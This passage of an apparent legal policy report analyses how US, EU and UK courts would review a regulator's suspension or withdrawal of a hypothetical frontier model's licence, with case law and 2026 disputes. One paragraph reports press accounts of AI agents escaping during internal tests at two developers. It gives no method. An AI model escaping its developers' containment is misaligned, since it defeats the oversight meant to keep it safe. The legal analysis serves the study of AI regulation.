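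The legal form of the table matters too. If the agency adopts it as a regulation, it must follow it even when that helps the developer, under a principle that the Supreme Court applied to a deportation case in *Accardi* (1954). If it publishes the table as guidance, it may depart from it, but it has to explain why. Guidance seems better while the agency is still learning how models fail. For Model M, it might look like this:

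| What happened | Starting penalty | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports an incident up to 24 hours late | Written warning and a plan to prevent a repeat | A second late report within two years leads to a fine |
| A manager deliberately withholds a report | Suspension, with a fine sought in court | Lying to the agency about it leads to revocation |
| The model meets trigger A | The developer disables the dangerous ability and takes a retest | Suspension if it cannot do so safely; revocation if repairs fail |
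| The model meets trigger B | Suspension during the investigation | Early return if the danger has gone; revocation if it remains |

The Fifth Circuit's factors from Steadman's case fit the first two rows better than the last two. The developer's intent is little help in assessing a model that can break into a company network. For triggers A and B, the agency should instead explain in its order whether anyone can remove the danger, how long that would take and what could happen in the meantime.

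Starting with a mild measure also builds the evidence for a harsher one. Ignored warnings were decisive in *Glover*, and an agency that has already tried restricting a feature can show that the restriction failed. But a regulator should not have to try every milder measure before revoking a licence. Four steps of 60 days each would take eight months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model twice, and a dishonest developer could use the early steps to delay revocation. The statute should allow the agency to begin with revocation where the developer has deceived it or where no repair would make the model safe, provided the order gives reasons.

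If a developer has already published a model's weights, revoking its licence can stop only the developer's own service and future releases. The agency would then have to defend revocation mainly as a deterrent, and it should explain why a fine would not deter equally well.

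## Stays, injunctions and final orders

A court may need months to decide whether a suspension was lawful, and rivals may have overtaken the model by then. The court's interim decision can therefore matter more than its final ruling. On 23 June 2022 the Food and Drug Administration ordered Juul, an e-cigarette maker, to take its products off the American market. The federal appeals court in Washington paused the order the next day, and within two weeks the agency put its own order on hold to review the evidence again. Juul kept selling, and in July 2025 the agency authorised the products. Without the court's pause, the company might have failed before then.

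### The tests for pausing an order

A stay pauses an agency's order while the court considers the case. A preliminary injunction tells officials what they must or must not do during that time. The tests are almost identical. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), which deals with injunctions, and *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which deals with stays, a judge considers:

- whether the challenger is likely to win;
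- whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo;
- how much a pause would harm the other side; and
- where the public interest lies.

The last two merge when the government is the defendant.

In 2026 Anthropic asked two courts to pause the Pentagon's measures against it, and the courts reached opposite decisions within two weeks. In California, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote in her decision, reproduced on a web forum as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that such broad measures did not seem aimed at the government's stated security interests. The measures would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

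In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, and that this counted as irreparable harm. But it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI supplier during a conflict. It did not say who was likely to win.

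They also used Anthropic's public statements against it, citing Amodei's assurance to customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. A developer that loses its licence will want to reassure its customers and investors in the same way, and the agency's lawyers will quote those reassurances.

### Whether to switch Model M back on

Suppose the agency has suspended Model M after it completed 58 of 100 test runs, and the developer asks for a stay. The developer can easily document its lost revenue. Damage to its market position is harder to measure, but customers who rebuild their software around a rival's model may never return. Anthropic had some evidence of such damage. According to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about the relationship, and one partner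 had switched to a competitor's model for its work with a federal agency.

Customers' losses count mostly as part of the public interest. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June export directive, said the order sidelined its engineers and threatened its survival, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact" and reports that the directive cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Model M's developer could argue that a suspension would likewise interrupt safety research.

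In response, the agency points to the danger of an attack, which is uncertain but could be very large. How courts treat such a danger depends a good deal on who raises it. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar exercises that might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and put the Navy's need to train first. In *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985), New York officials asked the appeals court in Washington to stop low-power testing at the Shoreham nuclear reactor on Long Island. The court refused because a challenger must show harm that is "both certain and great".

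A regulator defending its own order does not have to show that harm is likely. When doctors and patients challenged the emergency withdrawal of the diabetes drug phenformin, the judge left the withdrawal in place even though estimates of the deaths caused by the drug varied widely. Model M's developer would have to show that its losses were likely, while the agency could rely on a risk of harm.

Judge Posner put the whole balance into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). If P is the probability that the challenger will win the case, the court should grant a pause when:

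P × (challenger's harm without a pause) > (1 − P) × (other side's harm with one)

Suppose Model M's developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would lose $10 million a day for the 180 days until judgment, or $1.8 billion. The left side is 40 per cent of that, or $720 million. If an attack would cost $5 billion, the right side is 60 per cent of that, or $3 billion, multiplied by the extra chance of an attack while the model stays available. The two sides are equal when that chance is 24 per cent, or 1.2 per cent for a $100 billion catastrophe.

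The formula fits safety cases imperfectly because it ignores the danger a model poses whenever its developer would win the case. A developer can win because the agency denied it a hearing, even though its model may still be able to break into a company network. Counting the danger regardless of who would win lowers the two thresholds to about 14 and 0.7 per cent.

By this arithmetic, a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh any commercial loss. A judge should therefore ask the agency for evidence of how likely the attack is, and how likely it would still be if the gang switched to another model. The judge can also attach conditions to a stay, such as keeping Model M's network tools disabled, and a conditional stay may be the developer's best request.

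### Courts and the pace of new models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares those seven weeks with the 2026 disputes. The Washington dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

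| Period | Days | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| California complaint to preliminary injunction | 17 | 35% |
| Commerce directive, start to end | 18 | 37% |
| Washington stay request to refusal | 28 | 57% |
| First action against Anthropic (27 February) to final judgment in California (27 August) | 181 | 369% |
| Washington petition to ruling | 200 | 408% |

Interim rulings came within the time a typical model stays in the lead, and final rulings took about four times as long. Even the final rulings were quick by court standards. The Trump administration halted federal approvals for offshore wind leasing in January 2025. A court set the halt aside in December, and the government dropped its appeal the following June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026).

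A developer that wins after six months gets back a model that rivals have probably overtaken. The model still has some value, since companies go on selling older ones, and the ruling may also determine how the agency treats the developer's next model. Delay can hurt the public too, because a mistaken stay could leave a dangerous model available for six months.

### When the order ends before the ruling

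Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference to the parties, which often happens when an order is short-lived. Sawicki reported that Legion dropped its claims soon after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. As a result, no court reviewed the order, even though no judge had found the case moot.

In a similar dispute in 2025, the U.S. attorney general issued an order to put a federal official in charge of Washington, D.C.'s police. She rescinded it the day the city sued, the president's temporary power over the police later expired, and the city dropped its case (Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025)).

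An agency cannot always escape a lawsuit by withdrawing its order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said it would not put him back on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government's promise did not show that it would not do the same thing again. Lin applied this principle in Anthropic's case because the government still defended its actions and would not agree to an order against repeating them. But judges can be more trusting. In June 2026, one ruled that a challenge to a Justice Department fund was moot even though the department had never formally rescinded the fund, according to NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’ Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away*.

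Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too soon for review. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the Federal Aviation Administration barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace for about five weeks. The appeals court in Washington still ruled on the ban two years later, in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), and held that it violated international agreements on aircraft safety certificates.

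The exception has two conditions. First, the challenged action must end too soon for courts to review it fully, and a short AI suspension would easily qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016) that even two years was too short for full review of a government contract. Second, the challenger must show that it can reasonably expect to face the same action again. Legion would have had trouble showing this because it could not know whether officials would next restrict a model it used. Anthropic could have pointed to Kessler's remark in July that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal".

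Model M's developer can improve its chances by challenging both the particular suspension and the agency's general method, such as counting runs that used a leaked password. It should also identify any lasting effects of the suspension. For example, a ruling still matters after the suspension ends if the agency's penalty guidelines treat a past suspension as a reason for a harsher penalty.

### Who may sue

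A person who sues in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court could remedy. A developer that has lost its licence meets this test. A petitioner that files directly in the D.C. Circuit must set out the evidence of its standing in its first brief, as that court reminded Anthropic.

A customer may have standing to sue even though it has no right to a hearing before the agency. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex, and the order had interrupted that use. Standing also depends on the wording of the licensing statute. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the Supreme Court let shops challenge the FDA's refusal to authorise a manufacturer's e-cigarettes, because the statute allowed "any person adversely affected" to sue and the shops could not sell the products.

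Competitors usually gain when Model M goes offline, so they have no injury to sue over, but they may object when the agency restores the licence. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court let an existing radio station challenge a licence for a new rival because the statute allowed anyone adversely affected by the decision to appeal.

People who sue because they fear the model will have the hardest time showing standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge the rules that made it easier to obtain, because they neither prescribed nor used it. A measured risk is sometimes enough. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a chemical that damages the ozone layer, after an expert estimated the lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. That implied that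 two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop the disease. Nobody has a comparable estimate of a person's risk of being harmed by a frontier model, so a lawsuit to make the agency suspend Model M would probably fail for lack of standing.

### What a winner gets

The usual remedy for an unlawful order is vacatur, which cancels it. A court can instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the order in force (remand without vacatur), so a developer could win its case and still have to keep its model switched off. The court's choice depends on how serious the agency's mistakes were and how much disruption cancellation would cause.

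Lin cancelled the Pentagon's designation because Hegseth had violated the statute's substantive requirements. She contrasted this with *Hesai*, in which the agency had made only procedural mistakes and the appeals court left the listing in place. The government had also complied with her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any resulting harm. She relied on this again when she refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction by seven days.

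If the agency had no power to suspend Model M's licence, a court would probably cancel the suspension. If the agency had the power but withheld its logs from the developer, the court might leave the suspension in force for a few weeks while the agency corrected this. An agency that loses an early ruling should record what happens while the model is back online, because it may need that evidence to argue for a chance to correct its error without having the suspension cancelled.

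Lin also granted a permanent injunction, since cancelling the Pentagon's order would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out the president's instruction. The injunction did not restore all of Anthropic's military business, because a developer has to defeat every order that keeps its model off the market. After the September ruling in Washington, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude under the other statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

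*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits who benefits from an injunction. Several judges had blocked the president's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This matters little to a developer challenging its own suspension, because an injunction that lets it sell Model M also helps all its customers.

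A customer could gain much less. After *CASA*, an injunction for Legion might have allowed Anthropic to serve only Legion's Canadian engineers. Vacatur would have lifted the restriction for every user, and the Court expressly left open whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone. But the export control statute is largely exempt from the APA, so Legion might have been limited to an injunction. Similarly, if one developer challenges the agency's test protocol, others may have to bring their own cases or join a class action.

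### Why lost revenue is hard to recover

Nobody can sue the US government for money without its consent. The APA gives consent only for remedies "other than money damages". The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims but excludes those over decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration reported cyanide in two Chilean grapes and blocked the country's fruit. Growers and importers sued, alleging that the laboratory had bungled its tests. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Fisher Bros. v. United States* (1995) because the exclusion covered the decision to block the fruit, even if negligent tests had led to it. A developer that lost its licence over a faulty test would face the same defence.

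The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts rarely apply this rule to licences. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that a company whose permits to import rifles had been withdrawn had no property requiring compensation, because its right to import had always depended on the government's permission. A valuable licence can therefore entitle its holder to a hearing but not to compensation.

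Congress could create a right to compensation for suspensions that a court later finds unjustified. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's losses as irreparable only because the company had no way to recover them, so this right would help the agency oppose a stay. But an agency that could owe $1.8 billion might hesitate to suspend a dangerous model.

### What a statute can specify

Congress can avoid some of these disputes by writing the rules for court review into the licensing statute. It could send every challenge directly to the appeals court in Washington, which would remove a stage of litigation and produce one set of precedents, but a single panel of three judges might then decide the issue for the whole industry. If customers can sue in their home courts, a developer can look for a friendly court and join with customers based there. In the Reynolds case, a manufacturer based in North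 Carolina joined with shops in Texas and Mississippi to bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit. The statute should also cover related orders, or a developer may have to fight in two courts at once, as Anthropic did.

Deadlines can reduce how much of a model's useful life passes before a court rules. The TikTok law allowed 270 days before its ban took effect, and the Supreme Court ruled two days before they ran out. For Model M, Congress could require a decision on a stay within seven days and a final ruling within 90. Even 90 days is nearly twice the median lead, and a rushed court may misunderstand technical evidence or defer too readily. A court deadline may also be hard to enforce, so the statute should specify whether the suspension continues if the court misses it.

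An automatic stay would keep the licence in force until a court or review board had decided the case. Aviation law does this for ordinary revocations, so a pilot who appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board can normally keep flying, but an emergency order takes effect at once. The same division would suit frontier models, because a developer accused of late reporting can safely keep its licence until the ruling, while a model that criminals are using needs to be suspended immediately. Developers might appeal every ordinary order to gain time, and the agency might respond by labelling every order an emergency. The early independent ruling in Model M's suspension timetable would discourage the agency from doing so.

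Congress might also try to limit what courts can review. The statute behind Lin's case bars review "in any Federal court" when officials restrict disclosure of a determination. According to an article in Lawfare, those words might protect only the decision to keep information secret, and Lin later ruled on the designation. In Washington, the government suggested that the other statute left the court no power to grant a stay. The judges did not need to decide that question because they refused the stay anyway.

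Congress can sometimes prevent courts from pausing an order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a wartime price control law that did so, partly because temporary exemptions could have let prices run out of control before a final ruling. Courts might not uphold a similar restriction in a peacetime AI statute, especially if a suspension would bankrupt the developer before any judge considered it. A ban on constitutional claims would be even riskier, since courts try hard to avoid reading statutes to bar them. Congress would do better to let judges grant stays but direct them to consider the danger to the public and whether a narrower restriction would contain it.

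## Review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A developer needs no licence to sell Model M in the European Union, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make it take the model off the market. The United Kingdom has no comparable power over frontier models. Its courts have long reviewed decisions about other kinds of licence, and for some of them a judge decides the whole case afresh.

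### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally starts by asking a provider for information. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the Act's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

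*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural regulation of July 2026, gives testers unusually good access. The European Commission can demand the weights, the same access as the provider's own employees, and an end to any logging that would let the provider watch the tests. This would make it much harder for a developer to submit a weaker version of Model M or to learn which tasks the testers used.

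The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what may follow. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU; or
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

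A provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine requires intent or negligence, but a withdrawal request does not, so a careful developer could lose its EU market without being fined.

The maximum fine may be too low to force a rich company to obey. A developer that earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU would recover it from about 55 days of EU sales. The Commission could presumably open a second case if the developer kept the model on the market, but that would take time.

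Article 93 also has a gap in its wording that a developer's lawyers could use. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks for a new safeguard, but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat those words. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for withdrawal, the harsher measure, than for a new safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

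In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one based on evidence that looks sufficient before the provider has answered it. This power may be open to challenge because EU law does not allow an implementing rule to add an essential element that the parent law lacks. The regulation implements two clauses of the AI Act, one on how to run evaluations and the other on how to conduct cases that may end in fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it withdraw a model, so the regulation only adds a faster procedure.

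The right to a hearing is also clearer for fines than for withdrawals. Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's file without redactions, much like the cleared lawyer and engineer suggested earlier for Model M. The regulation does not extend these steps to a withdrawal under Article 93, so the provider would have to rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles a person to a hearing before the EU takes an individual measure against them.

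### How the Commission has used these powers

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

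The break-in at Hugging Face sharpened the Commission's tone. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

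In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. They covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

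Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The agents escaped during internal tests, and the AI Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI would have a better argument for exempting the research model it never meant to release than for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to the public.

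By early December the Commission had apparently not used these powers to withdraw a model or fine a provider. No EU court had interpreted them, so the best guide to a future case is how those courts have ruled in cases about chemicals, medicines and mergers.

### How EU judges review a technical decision

A provider has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg (called the Court of First Instance until 2009) to annul a Commission decision. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The General Court decides for itself whether the Commission had the power it used and followed the required procedure. As in the United States, it assesses the decision on the facts as they stood when the Commission made it.

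EU courts are more restrained when reviewing complex technical assessments. They intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. If Commission experts concluded that a model's success in a simulated cyberattack indicated real danger, the General Court would not substitute its own opinion for theirs.

Despite this restraint, courts still check the quality of the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for the machines. The Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports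 the conclusion. The Commission lost because the evidence for its prediction was not convincing enough.

This is a closer check than the American substantial evidence test. In the dispute over whether two of Model M's 20 successes relied on a leaked password, a US court would accept the agency's count if a reasonable person could have reached it. An EU court would check whether the count was right, and would defer to the agency only on what the count meant.

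Courts may also examine the experts on whom an authority relied. The Commission refused to let a Munich university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free because, it said, European companies made an equivalent. It had relied on a group of experts who apparently knew little about the fields in which the university would use the microscope. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held the refusal invalid. It explained that, to compensate for its wide technical discretion, an institution must examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons.

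Proportionality requires a measure to suit its purpose, burden the company no more than necessary, and cause no harm out of proportion to its aim. Courts allow some leeway in technical fields, but the Commission still has to explain why a milder measure would not have protected the public. In the United States, *Glover* imposes no such general duty.

Judges have the most freedom when they review fines. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, without a jury. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF over a vitamin cartel. A developer that challenges a fine therefore runs a small risk of having it increased.

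Challenging the Commission's decision in court does not suspend it. The court's president can suspend it if the company has a plausible case, the matter is urgent and the balance of interests favours suspension. Financial loss usually counts as urgent only if it threatens the company's survival, so a large AI developer would have trouble getting Model M switched back on.

### Acting before the science is settled

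European farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make a related human medicine useless. Nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk, but in December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned the additive. Pfizer sued. It was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case.

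In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is. Authorities can act without conclusive evidence that the risk is real and before anybody is harmed, but they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and it must provide adequate evidence of the risk.

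The court also allowed the Council to disagree with its scientific advisers, provided it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality as their advice. The Council met that test by relying on other parts of the advisers' report and on studies by other international and national bodies.

Critics of precaution argue that the rule favours regulators, because an official can nearly always find one study that raises a doubt. The case partly supports this, since the court upheld the ban even though the specialist committee had disagreed with the reasoning behind it. But an official who relied on speculation about what AI might do, without testing the model, would still fail this test.

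### Withdrawing something already allowed

Eleven weeks later, the same court ruled against the Commission in *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). The case concerned appetite suppressants that several countries had allowed for many years. In 1996 an EU committee of medical experts considered the risks, including a rare and usually fatal lung disease, and recommended keeping the drugs on sale with stronger warnings. In 1999 the committee changed its mind, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw them within 30 days.

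The first reason the Commission lost was that it had no power to give the order. EU law let it withdraw medicines only if they had been through a particular EU procedure for recognising other member states' authorisations. These drugs had national authorisations, and the 1996 review was only an optional consultation. The court held that countries had not transferred their powers to the Commission by choosing to follow the resulting advice.

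The court also held that the withdrawal would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to order it. The Commission accepted that it had to prove the drugs lacked efficacy. Yet the committee had relied on the data it already had in 1996, because the only two new studies were too poor to add anything. Medical opinion had changed, however. Under new guidelines, obesity treatments were judged by whether patients kept weight off for at least a year, and these drugs had only shown modest, short-term results.

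The court held that a new consensus among doctors could not justify withdrawal unless it was based on new data or information. If the science was uncertain, the Commission could rely on solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about a drug's safety or efficacy, without having to resolve those doubts. It could also ignore the makers' commercial losses, because public health takes precedence over economic interests.

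The Commission appealed and asked for the judgment to be suspended in the meantime. The court's president refused the suspension for lack of urgency in *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003). In July 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Case C-39/03 P* (2003) because the Commission had lacked the power to act. It did not rule on the need for new evidence, so the lower court's ruling on that point carries less authority than if the higher court had confirmed it.

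Artegodan put its drug back on sale in November 2003 and claimed about €1.65 million for the years it could not sell it, according to an advocate general's opinion on the legal database BAILII. The claim failed in 2010, and the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012). Salvatore (2017) explains in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle a company to compensation. The company has to show a sufficiently serious breach, which is difficult where the law is complicated and the regulator has wide discretion.

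The first judgment came 992 days after the Commission's order, about 20 times the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically keeps its lead.

### Withdrawing Model M from the EU market

Suppose the Commission tests Model M, which completes 58 of 100 runs of the cyber exercise, and orders the developer to withdraw it. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could do this even if nobody had yet used the model in an attack, as long as it explained in its assessment why success in the exercise suggested a real danger and acknowledged what the exercise left out. If the AI Act's scientific panel thought the exercise too artificial, the Commission could still go ahead, but it would have to answer the panel's argument in equally scientific terms.

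*Artegodan* would matter if the Commission had known about the model's abilities for some time. For example, the AI Office might see the same 58 successes before launch and accept the developer's safeguards. If expert opinion then shifted and the Commission decided a year later that no model this capable should be on sale, the developer would argue that the Commission had learned nothing new. The Commission could answer that argument with a fresh test showing that users could easily get round the safeguards, or with logs of an attempted attack.

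The comparison with medicines has limits. *Artegodan* interpreted a directive that listed the only grounds for withdrawing a drug, whereas Article 93 refers broadly to what is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Act also involves no authorisation, so the developer could not claim that officials had approved Model M. A court might therefore let the Commission change its mind more easily. But the developer's commercial interests could count for more than a drug maker's, because the AI Act aims to support innovation as well as safety.

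The developer's best argument may be proportionality. If the developer can disable Model M's network tools for European users, the Commission would need evidence that this would not work before ordering a full withdrawal. If the weights have been published, the developer could also argue that a recall would not retrieve the copies.

### Judicial review in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law that requires a licence to deploy a frontier model. In 2024 the Labour government promised requirements for companies that develop the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes proposed an AI authority in a private member's bill, but the bill would not require companies to get the authority's permission before deploying a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement and cannot order a company to withdraw one.

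If Parliament created a licence, a developer that lost it could normally seek judicial review, within three months at most. In 1984 Lord Diplock, a senior judge, sorted the grounds into illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety (now often called unfairness). A regulator acts illegally if it goes beyond its powers, misreads the statute or uses a power for the wrong purpose. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, as US judges have done since *Loper Bright*.

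How much fairness requires depends on what is at stake. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), the court held that the boxing authority could refuse a man a licence to manage boxers without giving him reasons or a hearing. The judge said that someone who already held a licence, by contrast, would be entitled to know the allegations, answer them and have an unbiased person decide. The US Supreme Court made much the same distinction in *Roth*.

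British courts have applied these rules even to modest licences. Harry Hook, a market trader in Barnsley, urinated in a side street after the public toilets had closed and swore at the council employee who told him off. The market manager banned him for life. In 1976 the Court of Appeal overturned the ban because the manager, who was in effect the prosecutor, had stayed in the room while a council committee considered Hook's case. Two of the judges also thought the punishment far too severe. An AI regulator should likewise keep the engineers who make the case against Model M out of the meeting that decides what happens to its licence.

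Irrationality is the hardest ground to prove. It goes back to a licensing case, *Wednesbury* (1947), in which a town let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition, saying courts could interfere only with a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it.

Judicial review also leaves most facts to the regulator. A judge can correct a mistake about an established and important fact, such as a miscounted test, but will not normally choose between experts. Even a developer that proves an error may get no remedy, because the court must usually refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Anthropic lost on a similar argument in Washington.

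### Licences as possessions

A developer could also invoke Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions for companies as well as individuals. British courts apply it under the Human Rights Act 1998. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, held that this protection covered a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol. It found that Sweden had been entitled to revoke the licence over irregularities in the restaurant's accounts, even though the business closed, but had violated the separate right to a fair hearing because the restaurant could not challenge the revocation in court.

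The state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the licence holder's interests. In *Megadat.com v Moldova* (2008), Moldova's largest internet provider had lost its licences because it did not tell the regulator in time that it had changed its address. The court found this punishment wholly out of proportion. Revoking Model M's licence over a report filed two hours late would invite the same criticism.

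British judges have sometimes doubted whether a licence that the holder cannot sell is a possession under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, although the goodwill of the business built on it usually is. Where the Article applies, the judge decides whether the measure was proportionate, not only whether it was rational.

Nigel Mott leased a salmon fishery in the Severn estuary and needed an annual licence to work it. He caught about 600 salmon a year until the Environment Agency, worried about fish stocks, limited him to 30 and then to even fewer. A judge found the limits irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because courts should be slow to reject a specialist agency's scientific predictions. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Mott in 2018, holding that the Agency had made his fishery almost worthless without considering compensation and so had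 placed an excessive burden on him.

In the United States, *Mitchell Arms* would make such a claim for compensation very difficult. Mott's case was exceptional, and he had done nothing wrong. A developer whose model could break into company networks would have a weaker claim than Mott, who fished by a traditional method.

Proportionality can also help a company that officials have singled out. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled for the bank because the Treasury had not heard from it first and could not explain why it had not restricted other banks that posed much the same risk. US courts allow officials to treat companies more unevenly under *Glover* and *Moog*.

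### Uber's appeals in London

Parliament sometimes lets a licence holder appeal on the merits, so that a court decides the whole question again. Transport for London, which licenses the capital's minicab companies, twice refused to renew Uber's licence. Uber appealed to a magistrates' court both times. The court had to decide whether Uber was "fit and proper" to hold a licence, and each time it granted a short one.

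TfL first refused Uber a licence in September 2017. It criticised how Uber reported serious crimes, how it arranged checks on drivers, and how it had explained software that could hide its cars from officials. By the hearing in June 2018, Uber had changed its managers and procedures. It accepted that TfL's decision had been right but argued that it had since reformed. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, agreed that Uber was now fit and proper. She granted it a 15-month licence instead of the usual five years, with conditions including an independent report every six months.

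In November 2019 TfL again refused Uber a licence. Unauthorised drivers had used a flaw in Uber's systems to put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber fixed the flaw and appealed. In September 2020 another judge, Tan Ikram, found it fit and proper despite its "historical failings" and granted an 18-month licence with conditions. Uber had kept operating because its old licence remained in force during the appeals.

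Uber would probably have lost both cases on judicial review, because the evidence supported TfL's decisions when it made them. Uber's later fixes would not have made those decisions unlawful.

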